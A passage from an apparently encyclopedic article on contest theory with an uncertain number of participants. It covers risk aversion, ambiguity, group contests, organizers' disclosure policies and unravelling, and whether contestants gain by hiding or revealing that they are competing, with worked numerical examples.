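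Uncertainty can also increase spending when contestants pay little by little. In a pay-per-bid auction, such as those once held by the website Swoopo, every bid costs a fee and the last person to bid wins. *Information Asymmetries in Pay-Per-Bid Auctions* (2010) finds that players who are unsure how many others are playing bid more often, which brings the auctioneer more revenue. A bid wins if nobody follows it, and the possibility of few rivals raises the chance of that by more than the possibility of many lowers it. The calculation fixes the actual number of players at the average and makes only their beliefs uncertain, so it differs slightly from Myerson and Wärneryd's comparison.

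### Contestants who dislike risk

A contestant who dislikes risk has reasons to spend both more and less. Spending more makes losing less likely, but it also makes a loss more painful. In *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, Cornes and Hartley (2008) review what happens when contestants know how many rivals they face. Risk aversion alone does not determine whether effort rises or falls. It reduces effort in a symmetric contest if contestants are also prudent, meaning that the value they put on extra money falls more and more slowly as they get richer.

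The usual way to combine risk aversion with an unknown number of rivals is to assume constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. Utility from wealth *m* is −e^(−*am*), where a larger *a* means greater risk aversion. If *aV* = 2, a contestant values a 50% chance of *V* the same as a sure 0.28*V*.

Let i be the number of rivals in a lottery contest. Write A for the average of i/(i + 1)² and W for the average of 1/(i + 1), which is the participant's chance of winning, both at the participant's own odds. A risk-neutral participant spends AV. Solving the same problem with constant absolute risk aversion gives

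x = A(1 − e^(−aV)) / (a[1 − W(1 − e^(−aV))]).

If at least one participant is certain to take part, W is 1/μ whether or not the number is known. Uncertainty then changes only A, and it reduces effort by the same proportion as for risk-neutral contestants. In the example with two or six contestants, effort falls by 11%, from 0.103V to 0.092V when aV = 2. Myerson and Wärneryd's result therefore still holds under this kind of risk aversion in the lottery contest.

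Risk aversion does raise or lower the *level* of effort, depending on how likely rivals are to take part. The next table again uses a pool of four potential contestants who each take part independently with probability q.

| q | Risk-neutral participant spends | Risk-averse participant spends (aV = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.067V | 0.113V |
| 0.25 | 0.140V | 0.148V |
| 0.50 | 0.201V | 0.146V |
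| 1 | 0.188V | 0.103V |

A participant who is probably alone expects to win, and effort works like insurance against the small chance that a rival turns up. Someone who dislikes risk buys more of it. When rivals are likely, a participant will probably lose whatever it spends, and caution reduces its effort. The formula puts the dividing line at a chance of winning of 66% when aV = 2, and always above one half. (A published abstract on this model gives the condition the other way round, with risk aversion reducing effort only when few contestants are likely to be active. That cannot be right at q = 1, where everyone knows the number and prudent contestants spend less.)

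Under risk aversion, a larger pool of potential contestants can still increase individual effort, but over a smaller range than under risk neutrality. When q is 0.1, enlarging the pool from two to four raises a risk-averse participant's effort from 0.061V to 0.113V. Enlarging it from ten to twenty lowers that effort from 0.143V to 0.130V, whereas a risk-neutral participant would still increase theirs.

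Other attitudes to risk can make the number of active contestants hard to predict. Cornes and Hartley construct a contest with ten identical risk-averse contestants and a prize of 1 that has more than one equilibrium. In one, all ten spend 0.056. In others, any three spend 0.184 each and the remaining seven spend nothing. A participant who knew there were ten contestants would still not know how many active rivals it faced. This cannot happen when contestants have constant absolute risk aversion.

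Contestants also differ in how much they dislike risk. Cornes and Hartley show that in large contests the more cautious drop out and only the least risk-averse compete, so a researcher who predicted spending from the risk attitudes of everyone eligible would underestimate it.

### When participants cannot put odds on the number

So far, participants have known how likely each number of rivals is. Economists call a situation ambiguous when people cannot assign such probabilities. In a common model of ambiguity, called maxmin expected utility, people consider a range of possible probabilities and choose the action whose lowest expected payoff across that range is highest.

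Levin and Ozdenoren's *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders* (2004) studies ambiguity about the number of bidders in auctions where only the winner pays. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, bidders prefer the seller to reveal the number. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they are indifferent, because their best bid is what the object is worth to them, however many rivals they have. A preference for knowing the number does not prove ambiguity, since *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions* (2017) reports an earlier finding that bidders in first-price auctions who merely dislike risk also want to know it.

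Some later work on ambiguity in auctions is not about the number of bidders. In *Revenue effects of ambiguity in multi-unit auctions*, Bougt, Ghosh and Liu (2025) study maxmin bidders who each want one of several items and know only their own valuation. They show that an auction in which winners pay their own bids brings in the most revenue if the range of probabilities that bidders consider is rich enough.

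Under the maxmin rule, participants in a lottery contest assume they face the largest possible number of rivals, because more rivals reduce the chance of winning at any level of effort. If they know only that there are two or six participants, they act as if there were six, and each spends 0.139V. If the two numbers are in fact equally likely, expected total effort is 0.56V, compared with 0.67V when participants know the odds and 0.75V when they know there are four participants. If they are sure that the probability of six is between 30% and 70%, they use 70%, and each spends 0.153V.

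Pessimism about the number of rivals raises bids in a first-price auction, because losing bidders pay nothing. In a lottery contest, it lowers spending by contestants who are certain to have at least one rival, because they don't get their spending back if they lose.

This can reverse if a participant might be alone. Participants who know only that there are one or two of them prepare for the worst and each spend 0.25V, the most they would spend if they knew the number of participants. If they knew that the two possibilities were equally likely, they would each spend only 0.167V. Ambiguity can therefore make a firm with no competitors spend as much as if it had one.

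Ambiguity can also have a different effect from known odds in the other contests. In the all-pay auction with two or six bidders, known odds leave expected total effort at V, but pessimistic bidders each spend V/6 on average, which lowers the expected total to 0.67V. In the heavy-tailed tournament, known odds raise each participant's effort from 0.100 to 0.119, but under ambiguity, participants who prepare for six reduce it to 0.048.

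These calculations are original and apply the most pessimistic rule in common use. Someone who also gave weight to the best case would spend closer to what they would if they knew the odds.

### Groups of unknown size

A company may know exactly who its rivals are but not how many people each has assigned to a project. Boosey and colleagues study group contests of this kind, in which the number of groups is fixed and only their sizes are random. The fall in total investment extends to two groups whose sizes follow different distributions, and does not require the sizes to be independent.

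Investment falls because of uncertainty about the groups' *relative* strength. Suppose two groups each have one or three members with equal probability. A group's chance of winning is its share of total investment, and every member of the winning group gains V. If both groups were known to have two members, total investment would be 0.50V. If their sizes vary independently, it averages 0.44V. If the sizes always match, so that both groups have one member or both have three, it averages 0.50V, so uncertainty has no effect.

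Boosey and colleagues find the same pattern in their general model. The reduction grows with the variance in the groups' relative impact on the contest. A shock that tends to enlarge all groups together, such as a boom in their industry, shrinks the reduction unless it strongly magnifies the differences between groups.

Uncertainty also weakens the group size paradox, in which a large group may do no better than a small one, or even worse, because its members leave the effort to one another. In the example, if everyone knew that one group had one member and the other had three, the lone member would invest 0.25V and each of the three would invest a third of that, giving each group an even chance of winning. Members who do not know the sizes cannot reduce their effort because their group is large. With independent sizes, each member invests 0.109V, so the group of three invests three times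 as much in total as the lone member and wins three times out of four.

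## Should an organizer announce how many have entered?

In a lottery contest, an organizer who wants as much total effort as possible has no reason to prefer announcing the number of participants to concealing it. This result is from Lim and Matros, and Jiao calls it disclosure irrelevance. When there may be two or six participants, expected total effort is 0.667V whether or not the organizer announces the number. That is 0.083V less than exactly four participants would exert, and the whole shortfall comes from variation in the number of participants, not from their ignorance of it.

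The policy does change what happens in individual contests.

| Participants | Total effort, announced | Total effort, concealed | Each gains on average, announced | Each gains on average, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50V | 0.33V | 0.250V | 0.333V |
| 6 | 0.83V | 1.00V | 0.028V | 0 |

Concealing the number of entrants benefits participants who turn out to have one rival and hurts those who turn out to have five. A participant who sees a 25% chance of one rival and a 75% chance of five expects to gain 0.083V under either policy. But total effort varies more under concealment, so an organizer who wanted it to be predictable would announce the number.

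### When an announcement changes total effort

Whether disclosure matters depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. Jiao, Qiang Fu and Jingfeng Lu study contests with k participants in which participant *i*, who exerts effort xᵢ, wins with probability f(xᵢ) / [f(x₁) + … + f(x_k)]. The impact function f, which determines how much a given effort counts, is f(x) = x in the lottery contest and f(x) = xʳ in the general Tullock contest.

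Suppose k identical participants know their number and all make the effort x. If one of them tries slightly harder, its chance of winning rises at the rate f′(x)(k − 1)/(k²f(x)), where f′ is the slope of f. In equilibrium, V times this rate equals 1, the cost of a unit of effort. With H(x) = f(x)/f′(x), the condition becomes

H(x) = V(k − 1)/k².

A participant who does not know k must choose one effort for all the possibilities, so it averages the right-hand side at its own odds. If H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the average effort of a participant is

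- under disclosure, the average of H⁻¹(V(k − 1)/k²);
- under concealment, H⁻¹ of the average of V(k − 1)/k².

Multiplying either by the average number of participants gives expected total effort. If H is a straight line, it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after H⁻¹. If H is concave, its inverse is convex, and by Jensen's inequality disclosure produces more effort. If H is convex, concealment does. (Ryvkin and Drugov's brief summary of this theorem has the last two cases the wrong way round.)

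The ratio x/H(x) is the percentage by which a contestant's impact rises when its effort rises by 1%. In a Tullock contest, this ratio equals r at every level of effort, and Jiao shows that no other impact function makes H a straight line. If H is concave, the ratio rises with effort. Contestants then raise their effort more when they learn that they have few rivals than they lower it when they learn that they have many.

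Jiao gives an example of each kind. With f(x) = eˣ − 1, H is concave. If V = 1 and the number of entrants is two or six, expected total effort is 0.736 under disclosure and 0.729 under concealment. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), H is convex, and the totals are 0.618 under disclosure and 0.621 under concealment. (The numbers here and below are original calculations unless a source is named.) In both examples, the better policy raises expected total effort by less than 1%.

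Even in Tullock contests, announcing the number of participants can change expected total effort. Jiao proves that it makes no difference for exponents r up to M/(M − 1), where M is the number of potential contestants. This limit is 1.2 when M is six. Suppose that r = 1.5 and that two or six participants are equally likely. In Kahana and Klunover's type of equilibrium, total effort under concealment averages V, the value of the prize. If the organizer announces the number, two participants spend 0.75V in total, and six spend at most V on average, since nobody has to accept an expected loss. Disclosure therefore produces at most 0.875V on average, and concealment produces at least 14% more.

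### When extra effort costs more

So far each unit of effort has cost the same. In a lottery contest where effort x costs c(x), participants who know their number increase their effort until

x · c′(x) = V(k − 1)/k².

Here x · c′(x) takes the place of H(x). If c(x) = x²/2, this expression equals x², which is convex, so concealing the number of participants produces more effort. With V = 1 and an equal chance of two or six participants, those who know the number each make an effort of 0.500 when there are two and 0.373 when there are six, so the expected total is 1.618. Participants who don't know the number each make an effort of 0.408, so the expected total is 1.633.

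Concealment therefore raises expected total effort by 0.9%. As in the all-pay auction with quadratic costs, it does so by making effort steadier, while participants' total costs average 0.333 under both policies. The gain is larger if a participant may be alone. When one and seven participants are equally likely, expected total effort is 1.309 under concealment and 1.225 under disclosure, a difference of 7%.

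The same cost function can lead to a different recommendation in a tournament. Participants increase their effort until c′(x) equals the marginal benefit b(k), so the better policy depends on the curvature of c′. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that concealment is better if marginal cost rises with effort at an increasing rate, and disclosure is better if it rises at a decreasing rate. With quadratic costs, marginal cost rises at a constant rate, and the policy doesn't affect total effort.

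If effort x costs x^1.5, an organizer should conceal the number of participants in a lottery contest but announce it in a tournament. Knowing only that extra effort is costly is not enough to tell which policy is better. The distribution of luck does not affect the choice, except that disclosure has no effect if b(k) is the same for every possible number of participants, as it is when luck is uniform and there are at least two participants. Heavy-tailed luck reverses the effect of uncertainty compared with a known number equal to the average, but it does not change which policy is better.

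In *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry*, Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2017) find that an organizer prefers to conceal the number of entrants when the cost of bidding is convex and to disclose it when the cost is concave. Each bidder receives a signal about the value of the prize, and that signal can affect the bidder's probability of entering. The result does not extend to cases where bidders' probabilities of entering differ for other reasons, such as when an incumbent always enters and newcomers rarely do.

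The effect can be much larger in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest. Suppose bidders value the prize at 1, effort x costs x², and the number of bidders is equally likely to be two or six. Total effort averages 1.33 when bidders know there are two of them and 1.71 when they know there are six, so the average under disclosure is 1.52. Under concealment it is 1.75, which is 15% more.

The next table separates the effect of a varying number of entrants from the effect of not knowing that number. The prize is always worth 1. In the first column of figures the number is fixed and known, in the second it varies and entrants are told it, and in the third it varies and they are not told.

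| Contest | Four participants, known | Two or six, announced | Two or six, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, constant unit cost | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Lottery, cost x²/2 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| All-pay auction, constant unit cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All-pay auction, cost x² | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| Heavy-tailed tournament, cost x²/2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In the all-pay auction with quadratic costs, variation in the number of contestants lowers total effort, but contestants' not knowing the number raises it by more. In the heavy-tailed tournament, the whole increase in total effort comes from the variation.

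### Announcing only a range

An organizer could also reveal part of what it knows, for instance that there are more than two participants. Jiao allows the organizer to divide the possible numbers into ranges and announce only which range contains the actual number, then compares any such scheme with one that merges two neighbouring ranges. If H is convex, every merger increases expected effort, so the best scheme has a single range, which is full concealment. If H is concave, every merger reduces expected effort, so the organizer should announce the exact number. In a Tullock contest, none of these schemes changes expected total effort.

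For example, suppose a lottery contest with cost x²/2 and V = 1 is equally likely to have two, four or six participants. Expected total effort is 1.656 if the organizer announces the exact number, 1.660 if it announces only "two" or "more than two", and 1.667 if it says nothing. The partial announcement produces an amount of effort between the other two policies here, and it never produces more than the better of them.

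### When contestants decide whether to enter

The results so far mostly assume that something outside the contest determines who takes part. But a firm may look at the rules before deciding whether to enter, and an announcement could affect that decision too.

In Fu, Jiao and Lu's *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry* (2011), entering has a fixed cost, such as buying laboratory equipment or turning down other work. In equilibrium, each potential contestant enters with the probability that makes its expected gain from competing equal to this cost. They find that an organizer cannot do better by announcing the number of entrants if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Jiao's thesis gives a more precise result for Tullock contests, where a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to x^r for effort x, and that effort costs x^α. If r is low enough that contestants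 choose a definite effort rather than randomize, concealing the number produces more total effort when α is above 1 and the same total effort when α is 1.

Entrants break even on average, so what they spend on effort must equal the expected value of the prize handed out minus their entry costs. If four potential contestants each enter with probability q, at least one enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, and their total effort costs average

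[1 − (1 − q)⁴]V − 4q × (entry cost).

The policy does not appear in this formula, and it does not affect q, because a participant's average effort cost in these contests is the same whether or not it knows the number of entrants. The policy changes only how much effort participants exert for that cost. In a lottery contest with V = 1, effort cost x²/2 and an entry cost of 0.368, each of the four potential entrants enters with probability one half under either policy. Total effort costs average 0.20 in both cases, but expected total effort is 0.84 under disclosure and 0.90 under concealment.

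Contestants may also choose among several contests. In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, each contestant has a level of skill known only to them, picks one contest, and then chooses their effort. In this model, telling contestants how many competitors are in their contest before they choose their effort doesn't affect which contest they pick, their expected effort or how well the organizers do.

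A contestant's expected prize depends on how many people with greater skill have picked the same contest, but its average is the same whether or not the contestant learns the number. The model also assumes that effort has a constant unit cost, so equal average prizes lead to equal average effort. Announcing the number of entrants therefore doesn't change average effort, even when contestants differ in skill and choose freely which contest to enter. Rising unit costs would probably undermine this result, as they do in other models.

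The ranking of disclosure and concealment can depend on what other private information contestants have. In *On disclosure of participation in innovation contests*, Chen, Galariotis and colleagues (2023) study an all-pay auction with two potential bidders who have private entry costs. Concealment raises the expected total bid and the expected winning bid, while disclosure is better for the bidders' welfare and more often gives the prize to the right bidder. They report that these results contrast sharply with those for contests in which entry is not a choice. An organizer who also cares about contestants' welfare therefore has to weigh it against effort, a conflict that did not arise in the lottery examples.

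### Announcing numbers and values together

A list of entrants often reveals more than their number. Leaderboards for online competitions, such as those on the data-science platform Kaggle, can show each team's size, skills and past results. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* begins with an all-pay auction between individuals who each know only what the prize is worth to them. It finds that revealing both the number of entrants and their valuations always lowers expected total effort, compared with keeping everything private.

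Without disclosure, the entrant who values the prize most bids the most and wins, and total effort averages the second-highest valuation. With disclosure, only the top two entrants bid. Suppose they value the prize at 100 and 60. The second entrant knows it is at a disadvantage and bids nothing 40% of the time, so its bid averages 18. The first bids 30 on average, since it never needs to bid more than 60. Their bids total 48 on average, a fifth below the second-highest valuation. The entrant who values the prize less also wins 30% of the time.

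The loss from disclosure can be smaller when averaged over all possible valuations. If there are two entrants and every valuation from 0 to 1 is equally likely, total effort averages 0.333 when the organizer conceals the number of entrants and 0.278 when the organizer discloses it, which is 17% less. The policy doesn't affect who enters, because a person who is only just willing to enter gains something only if nobody else enters.

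Effort has a constant unit cost here, so announcing the number of entrants alone makes no difference. The fall in effort therefore comes from revealing their valuations. A government that published only the number of bidders for a contract would avoid this fall, but one that published their names might not, if rivals could work out from a name how much that bidder wanted the contract.

Contests between groups can reverse the result. In the paper's main model, a group's performance is the largest investment by any one member, and everyone in the winning group benefits. Members who do not know each other's valuations hold back, hoping that someone else will invest more. If each group learns its own members' valuations but not its rivals', the member who values winning most can take the lead, and total investment rises. In the paper's example, the US Department of Defense keeps competing contractors'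 information separate, but research units within a contractor can usually see each other's work.

In one example, two groups of two people all enter, and every valuation from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The sum of the two groups' best investments averages 0.333 with no disclosure, 0.533 with disclosure inside groups and 0.467 with full disclosure to everyone. Full disclosure solves the problem inside each group, but it also discourages the weaker leader. In general, it can raise or lower total investment.

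### Organizers who want the best entry

About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a public contest for programmers, but many were inactive. Ryvkin and Drugov ask whether Netflix should have disclosed how many were active. The answer can depend on whether the organizer wants more total effort or a better winning entry.

All participants in a lottery contest make the same effort, so the winner's effort is the same as everyone else's. If two and six participants are equally likely, the winner's effort averages 0.194V under disclosure and 0.167V under concealment, although expected total effort is the same. This is because concealment shifts effort from contests with two participants to contests with six. Total effort rises by 0.17V in a contest of six, which adds only 0.03V per participant, but falls by the same amount in a contest of two, which reduces each participant's effort by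 0.08V.

The ranking of disclosure and concealment can change if a participant may be alone. When there are either one or seven participants, the winner's effort averages 0.061V under disclosure and 0.107V under concealment. A lone participant who knows there are no rivals wins with a worthless entry. Under concealment, a lone participant still prepares for rivals, and all of that effort goes into the winning entry.

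Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Population uncertainty and revealing contestants*, find a similar reversal when the number of contestants follows a Poisson distribution. Disclosure and concealment bring in the same expected revenue, but the winner's expected payment is higher under disclosure if the average number of contestants is large enough, and higher under concealment if it is low. The table shows this pattern in an all-pay auction with equal valuations and a constant unit cost.

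| Average number (Poisson) | Expected total effort, either policy | Expected best effort, announced | Expected best effort, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.264V | 0.170V | 0.200V |
| 2 | 0.594V | 0.369V | 0.374V |
| 4 | 0.908V | 0.529V | 0.482V |

The organizer does better by concealing the number of participants until the average number rises to just above two. At that point, a participant has no rivals 12% of the time. With a higher average, lone participants become rare and the organizer does better by announcing the number.

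Chen reaches a related result for research contests in which bidders value the prize differently. With more than two potential bidders, concealing the number of entrants produces a higher expected winning bid if each is unlikely to take part, while disclosing it does so if each is likely to take part and likely to value the prize highly. An organizer would therefore need a fairly good idea of how many people might enter, and how keen they are, before choosing a policy on these grounds. The journal published a corrigendum to Chen's paper in November 2021.

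In a tournament, luck can add to output, as when a research team stumbles on a good idea. The best output is then the effort each participant makes plus the best draw of luck. An announcement doesn't affect luck, so it can change the best output only by changing effort. In the heavy-tailed tournament with two or six participants, the effort behind the winning output averages 0.190 under disclosure and 0.119 under concealment, although total effort averages 0.476 in both cases. A sponsor looking for a single breakthrough may therefore have a strong reason to announce the number, if it is confident that at least two teams are working on the problem.

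### Can an organizer keep the number secret?

All these comparisons assume that the organizer commits to a policy before it learns the number of entrants. Without commitment, the organizer can see the number before deciding whether to reveal it. Lim and Matros find in *Contests with a stochastic number of players* that the organizer always reveals the number in this case.

To see why, suppose four potential contestants each enter a lottery contest with probability one half. The organizer can prove how many entered but cannot lie about it. If participants infer nothing from the organizer's silence, each spends 0.201V.

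1. Two participants who know their number spend 0.250V each, the most for any number. An organizer with two participants therefore announces it.
2. Participants realize that silence rules out two, and each now spends 0.171V when the organizer is silent. Three who know their number spend 0.222V each, so an organizer with three announces it as well.
3. Silence now means one participant or four. A participant considers these equally likely and spends 0.094V. Four who know their number spend 0.188V each, so an organizer with four also makes an announcement.
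4. Only an organizer with a single participant remains silent. That participant understands what silence means and spends nothing.

Economists call this process unravelling. In the contest with two or six participants, it takes one step, because an organizer with two participants announces the number, and participants can then infer from silence that there are six.

The argument works only if participants know that the organizer has counted them. If the organizer might not know the number, its silence could simply mean that it doesn't, so an organizer with a large field could stay silent without revealing the field's size. Participants must also know what the organizer wants. A government trying to reduce wasteful lobbying would want to announce a lone lobbyist, who would then spend nothing, and after that the largest fields. Silence would then mean that exactly two lobbyists had entered,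 and each would spend 0.25V.

In a lottery contest with a constant unit cost, disclosure and concealment give the same expected total effort, so unravelling does not reduce it. A sunshine law would in theory change little there, because an organizer that wanted effort would publish the number anyway. Jiao notes that unravelling occurs whatever the impact function, and that it harms an organizer who would have got more effort from concealment. In the all-pay auction with quadratic costs, losing the ability to commit would reduce total effort from 1.75 to 1.52. An organizer who prefers disclosure doesn't need to commit, because unravelling leads to disclosure.

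Jiao suggests two ways to make concealment credible. The first is to involve a third party, either a notary who certifies that the organizer is following its announced rules or an independent body that runs the contest and keeps the number of entrants secret. This is worthwhile only if it costs less than the extra effort is worth. In the lottery contest with either two or six participants and cost x²/2, concealment adds only 0.9% to total effort, so even a modest fee could cancel the gain.

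The second is reputation, which requires an organizer that holds contests repeatedly. Revealing a small number raises effort in the current contest, but contestants may then expect the organizer to reveal the number in every later one. In the same lottery contest, an organizer that finds only two participants can raise their total effort from 0.82 to 1.00 by breaking its promise and revealing the number. If contestants never trust it again, it loses 0.015 in each future contest. The gain of 0.18 equals the loss over about twelve future contests, so the organizer will keep its promise only if it values effort in the next contest at more than 92% of effort in the current one.

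Reputation gives an organizer more reason to keep a promise of silence when concealment is worth more. If four potential contestants each take part with probability one half and costs are again x²/2, breaking the promise raises effort by at most 0.10 in the current contest and lowers it by 0.06 in each later one. The organizer then keeps quiet as long as it values effort in the next contest at more than about 64% of effort in the current one. A research agency that funds a similar competition every year might meet that condition, but the sponsor of a single prize has no later contests to protect and would need a third party to make its promise credible.

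## Does a contestant gain by hiding or by revealing that it is competing?

Contests often have no organizer to control what contestants learn about each other. A firm decides for itself whether to announce a research project, and other firms must decide how much to spend without knowing whether it has one. The choice matters most when everyone knows that one contestant is competing but is unsure about the other.

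### A hidden rival

Suppose A is certain to compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth V. B is equally strong and values the prize equally, but competes only with probability q. B knows that A is competing, while A knows q but not whether B is competing. The figures in this example, like others below, are original calculations unless credited to a source.

If A spends a and an active B spends b, A's expected gain is

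(1 − q)V + qV · a/(a + b) − a.

A wins without effort if B is absent, so its effort pays only if B is active. A therefore increases its spending until qVb/(a + b)² = 1. An active B certainly faces A, so it increases its own spending until Va/(a + b)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if a = qb, which gives

a = Vq²/(1 + q)² and b = Vq/(1 + q)².

B then wins with probability 1/(1 + q) and gains V/(1 + q)² on average. If A can see whether B is active, each spends V/4 when B is active, and A spends nothing when B is absent. The table compares the two cases at q = 0.5.

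| | B hidden | B visible if active |
|---|---|---|
| A spends if B is active | 0.111V | 0.250V |
| A spends if B is absent | 0.111V | 0 |
| An active B spends | 0.222V | 0.250V |
| An active B gains on average | 0.444V | 0.250V |
| A gains on average | 0.556V | 0.625V |
| Expected total effort | 0.222V | 0.250V |

Secrecy helps B because A limits its effort in case it has no rival. B can then make slightly less effort than it would if A knew it was competing, and still win two times out of three. A is worse off in both situations, since it wastes effort when B is absent and makes too little when B competes.

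Expected total effort is 2Vq²/(1 + q)² under secrecy and qV/2 under disclosure. Secrecy therefore lowers it by

qV(1 − q)² / (2(1 + q)²),

which is positive for every q between 0 and 1. Among equals who are all equally likely to take part, by contrast, disclosure makes no difference to expected total effort. Here A and B are equally strong but hold different beliefs about whether they have a rival.

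The less likely A thinks B is to compete, the more B gains by hiding. At q = 0.1, an active B wins ten times out of eleven and has an average payoff of 0.826V. At q = 0.9, its average payoff is only 0.277V, slightly more than the 0.250V it would get if A knew it was competing.

B gains even more from secrecy in an all-pay auction. When two equal bidders know about each other, their bids add up on average to the full value of the prize, so B gains nothing on average. If B is hidden, A can bid zero and still win with probability at least 1 − q, so it never bids more than qV. B can then win by bidding just above qV, which leaves it with (1 − q)V. Hiding B leaves A's average gain at (1 − q)V but reduces expected total effort from qV to q²V, or from 0.50V to 0.25V at q = 0.5. This is an example of why Chen and colleagues do not extend their disclosure rule to bidders with different probabilities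 of taking part.

### When one contestant is stronger

In *Disclosure policy in Tullock contests with asymmetric stochastic entry*, Fu, Lu and Zhang (2016) study two contestants who may differ in how much they value the prize and how likely they are to take part. They find that disclosure affects expected total effort only through what they call a balance effect. Effort is higher under the policy that makes the competition more even.

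In the lottery contest, the effect takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose A values the prize at v_A and B values it at v_B. If B is hidden, A gets the prize for nothing with probability 1 − q, so it spends as if the prize were worth only q·v_A. The contest is then between values of q·v_A and v_B instead of v_A and v_B. Secrecy raises expected total effort if

√q · v_A > v_B.

At q = 0.5, hiding B raises expected total effort only if A values the prize more than 1.41 times as much as B does. For example, if A values it at 2, B values it at 1, and they know about each other, A's higher valuation discourages B, and expected total effort is 0.333. If B is hidden, A spends as if the prize were worth 1, which makes the contest even and raises expected total effort to 0.375. When the two value the prize equally, the contest is already even, so doubt about B makes it uneven and lowers expected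 total effort.

Secrecy helps an active B whatever its strength, as long as A knows what that strength would be. B's average gain under secrecy is v_B³/(q·v_A + v_B)², which is higher than its gain in the open whenever q is below 1. In the example with values of 2 and 1, the gain rises from 0.111 in the open to 0.250 under secrecy. An organizer who wants effort and a rival who wants to win can both prefer secrecy in this example, but they disagree when A and B are equally strong.

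### Why silence need not give B away

The unravelling that leads an organizer to reveal the number of participants may never start when a rival is hidden. An active B prefers to stay hidden, so its silence would be informative only if absent rivals announced that they were not competing.

If B always proved its absence when it was absent, A would conclude from silence that B was active and would spend 0.25V. B's average gain would then fall to 0.25V, just as if it had announced itself. But an absent B has no stake in the contest, so it gains nothing from saving A wasted effort. It might have a reason to prove its absence if A's effort threatened it, as when a country without a weapons programme fears its neighbour's arms build-up.

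Even then, it might have no way to prove that it is not competing. A firm can prove that it has a research project by showing a laboratory at work. Showing an empty laboratory would not prove that it has no project, because the project could be somewhere else. The firm would have to open every place where a project could be and convince A that the list was complete.

Inspections can give A partial evidence of whether B is active. Suppose q = 0.5 and inspectors would find an active B four times out of five, with no false alarms. If they find nothing, A lowers its estimate that B is active from 50% to 17% and spends only 0.020V. Inspections raise A's average gain from 0.556V to 0.602V. An active B that escapes detection gains 0.735V, compared with 0.444V without inspections. But allowing for the risk of being caught, an active B expects only 0.347V, so it would prefer no inspections.

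In *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, Ewerhart and Lareida show that contestants with verifiable information about their costs, valuations or abilities reveal all of it when luck affects the result and the contest is sufficiently uneven. The weakest possible underdog reveals its weakness so that the favourite will try less hard, and the strongest possible favourite reveals its strength to discourage the underdog. When only one side has private information, that side reveals all of it whether or not the contest is uneven.

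Their result does not rule out a hidden B, even though the hidden-rival example also has private information on one side only. The result depends on the weakest contestants having evidence of their weakness and something to gain from a more relaxed opponent, and an absent rival has no such evidence and nothing to gain.

Ewerhart and Lareida note that full disclosure may fail when information can't be verified. They prove that contestants always ignore cheap talk, meaning claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. In the example, an active B would gain by denying that it was competing, so A should not believe a bare denial.

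### Scaring a rival off

A contestant might instead announce itself in the hope that others will give up. In the lottery contest, however, just learning that B is active makes A spend more. If the two are equal and q = 0.5, A's spending more than doubles.

If B is equal to A, it would not do better by spending first and letting A see how much. If B spends b, A's best reply leaves B with a gain of √(Vb) − b, which is at most 0.25V, the same as B gains when both choose at once. To make A give up, B would have to spend V, the whole value of the prize.

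B can gain by revealing its presence if A can withdraw and save a fixed cost. Suppose q = 0.5 and A must pay 0.3V to stay in the contest, before choosing its effort. If B is hidden, A expects to gain 0.556V before this cost, so it stays. If A knows B is active, it expects only 0.25V, which is less than the cost, so it leaves and B wins without effort. When A expects active rivals to hide, B therefore gains V by revealing itself, compared with 0.444V by hiding.

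But once A expects active rivals to reveal themselves, hiding becomes attractive again. A would take silence to mean that it had no rival and would make almost no effort, so a hidden B could win nearly the whole prize with little effort. If proving its presence costs B 0.1V, then in equilibrium an active B reveals itself about 94% of the time and otherwise hides, and A thinks there is a 5% chance that a silent B is active. If the fixed cost is below 0.25V, A stays even if it knows about B, so B has no reason to reveal itself.

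### Revealing strength is a different problem

Most theory about what contestants choose to reveal concerns how strong they are, not whether they are competing. Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, ’tis Folly to be Wise*, give the example of nuclear arsenals. The United States disclosed that it had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, while China and Pakistan preferred not to be open about theirs.

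In one model of a lottery contest, everyone knows how much A values the prize, but only B knows whether its own value is low or high. Competition is fiercest when the two contestants' values are close. A high-value B wants to reveal its value to a weak A, which will be discouraged, but not to a strong A, which will compete harder. A low-value B wants to reveal its value to a strong A but not to a weak one. If B's low and high values are equally likely, A counts as strong when its value is above the geometric mean of those two values (the square root of their product) and weak when it is below.

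Suppose B's value is 4 or 9 with equal probability, so the geometric mean is 6. The table shows average gains and effort when A values the prize at 5 and when A values it at 7.

| | A's value 5, B's value hidden | A's value 5, B's value revealed | A's value 7, B's value hidden | A's value 7, B's value revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gains if its value is 9 | 3.63 | 3.72 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| B gains if its value is 4 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
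| B gains on average | 2.22 | 2.25 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| A gains on average | 1.08 | 1.09 | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| Expected total effort | 2.74 | 2.72 | 3.22 | 3.24 |

If B must choose a policy before it learns its value, the high-value case matters more because B then has more to win. B therefore chooses to reveal its value to the weaker A and hide it from the stronger one. Denter and Sisak prove that A always agrees with this choice when the two values are equally likely, and that the choice also reduces total effort. Both sides benefit from the milder competition. In this example, however, the policy changes average gains by less than 2%, whereas an active B gained 78% more by hiding its presence from an equal A.

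A and B no longer agree if B may be absent, because their agreement depends on Denter and Sisak's assumption that B always spends something, whatever its value. A strong A benefits from not knowing B's value partly because its precautionary effort discourages a low-value B. If B is absent, A has no rival to discourage and that effort is wasted.

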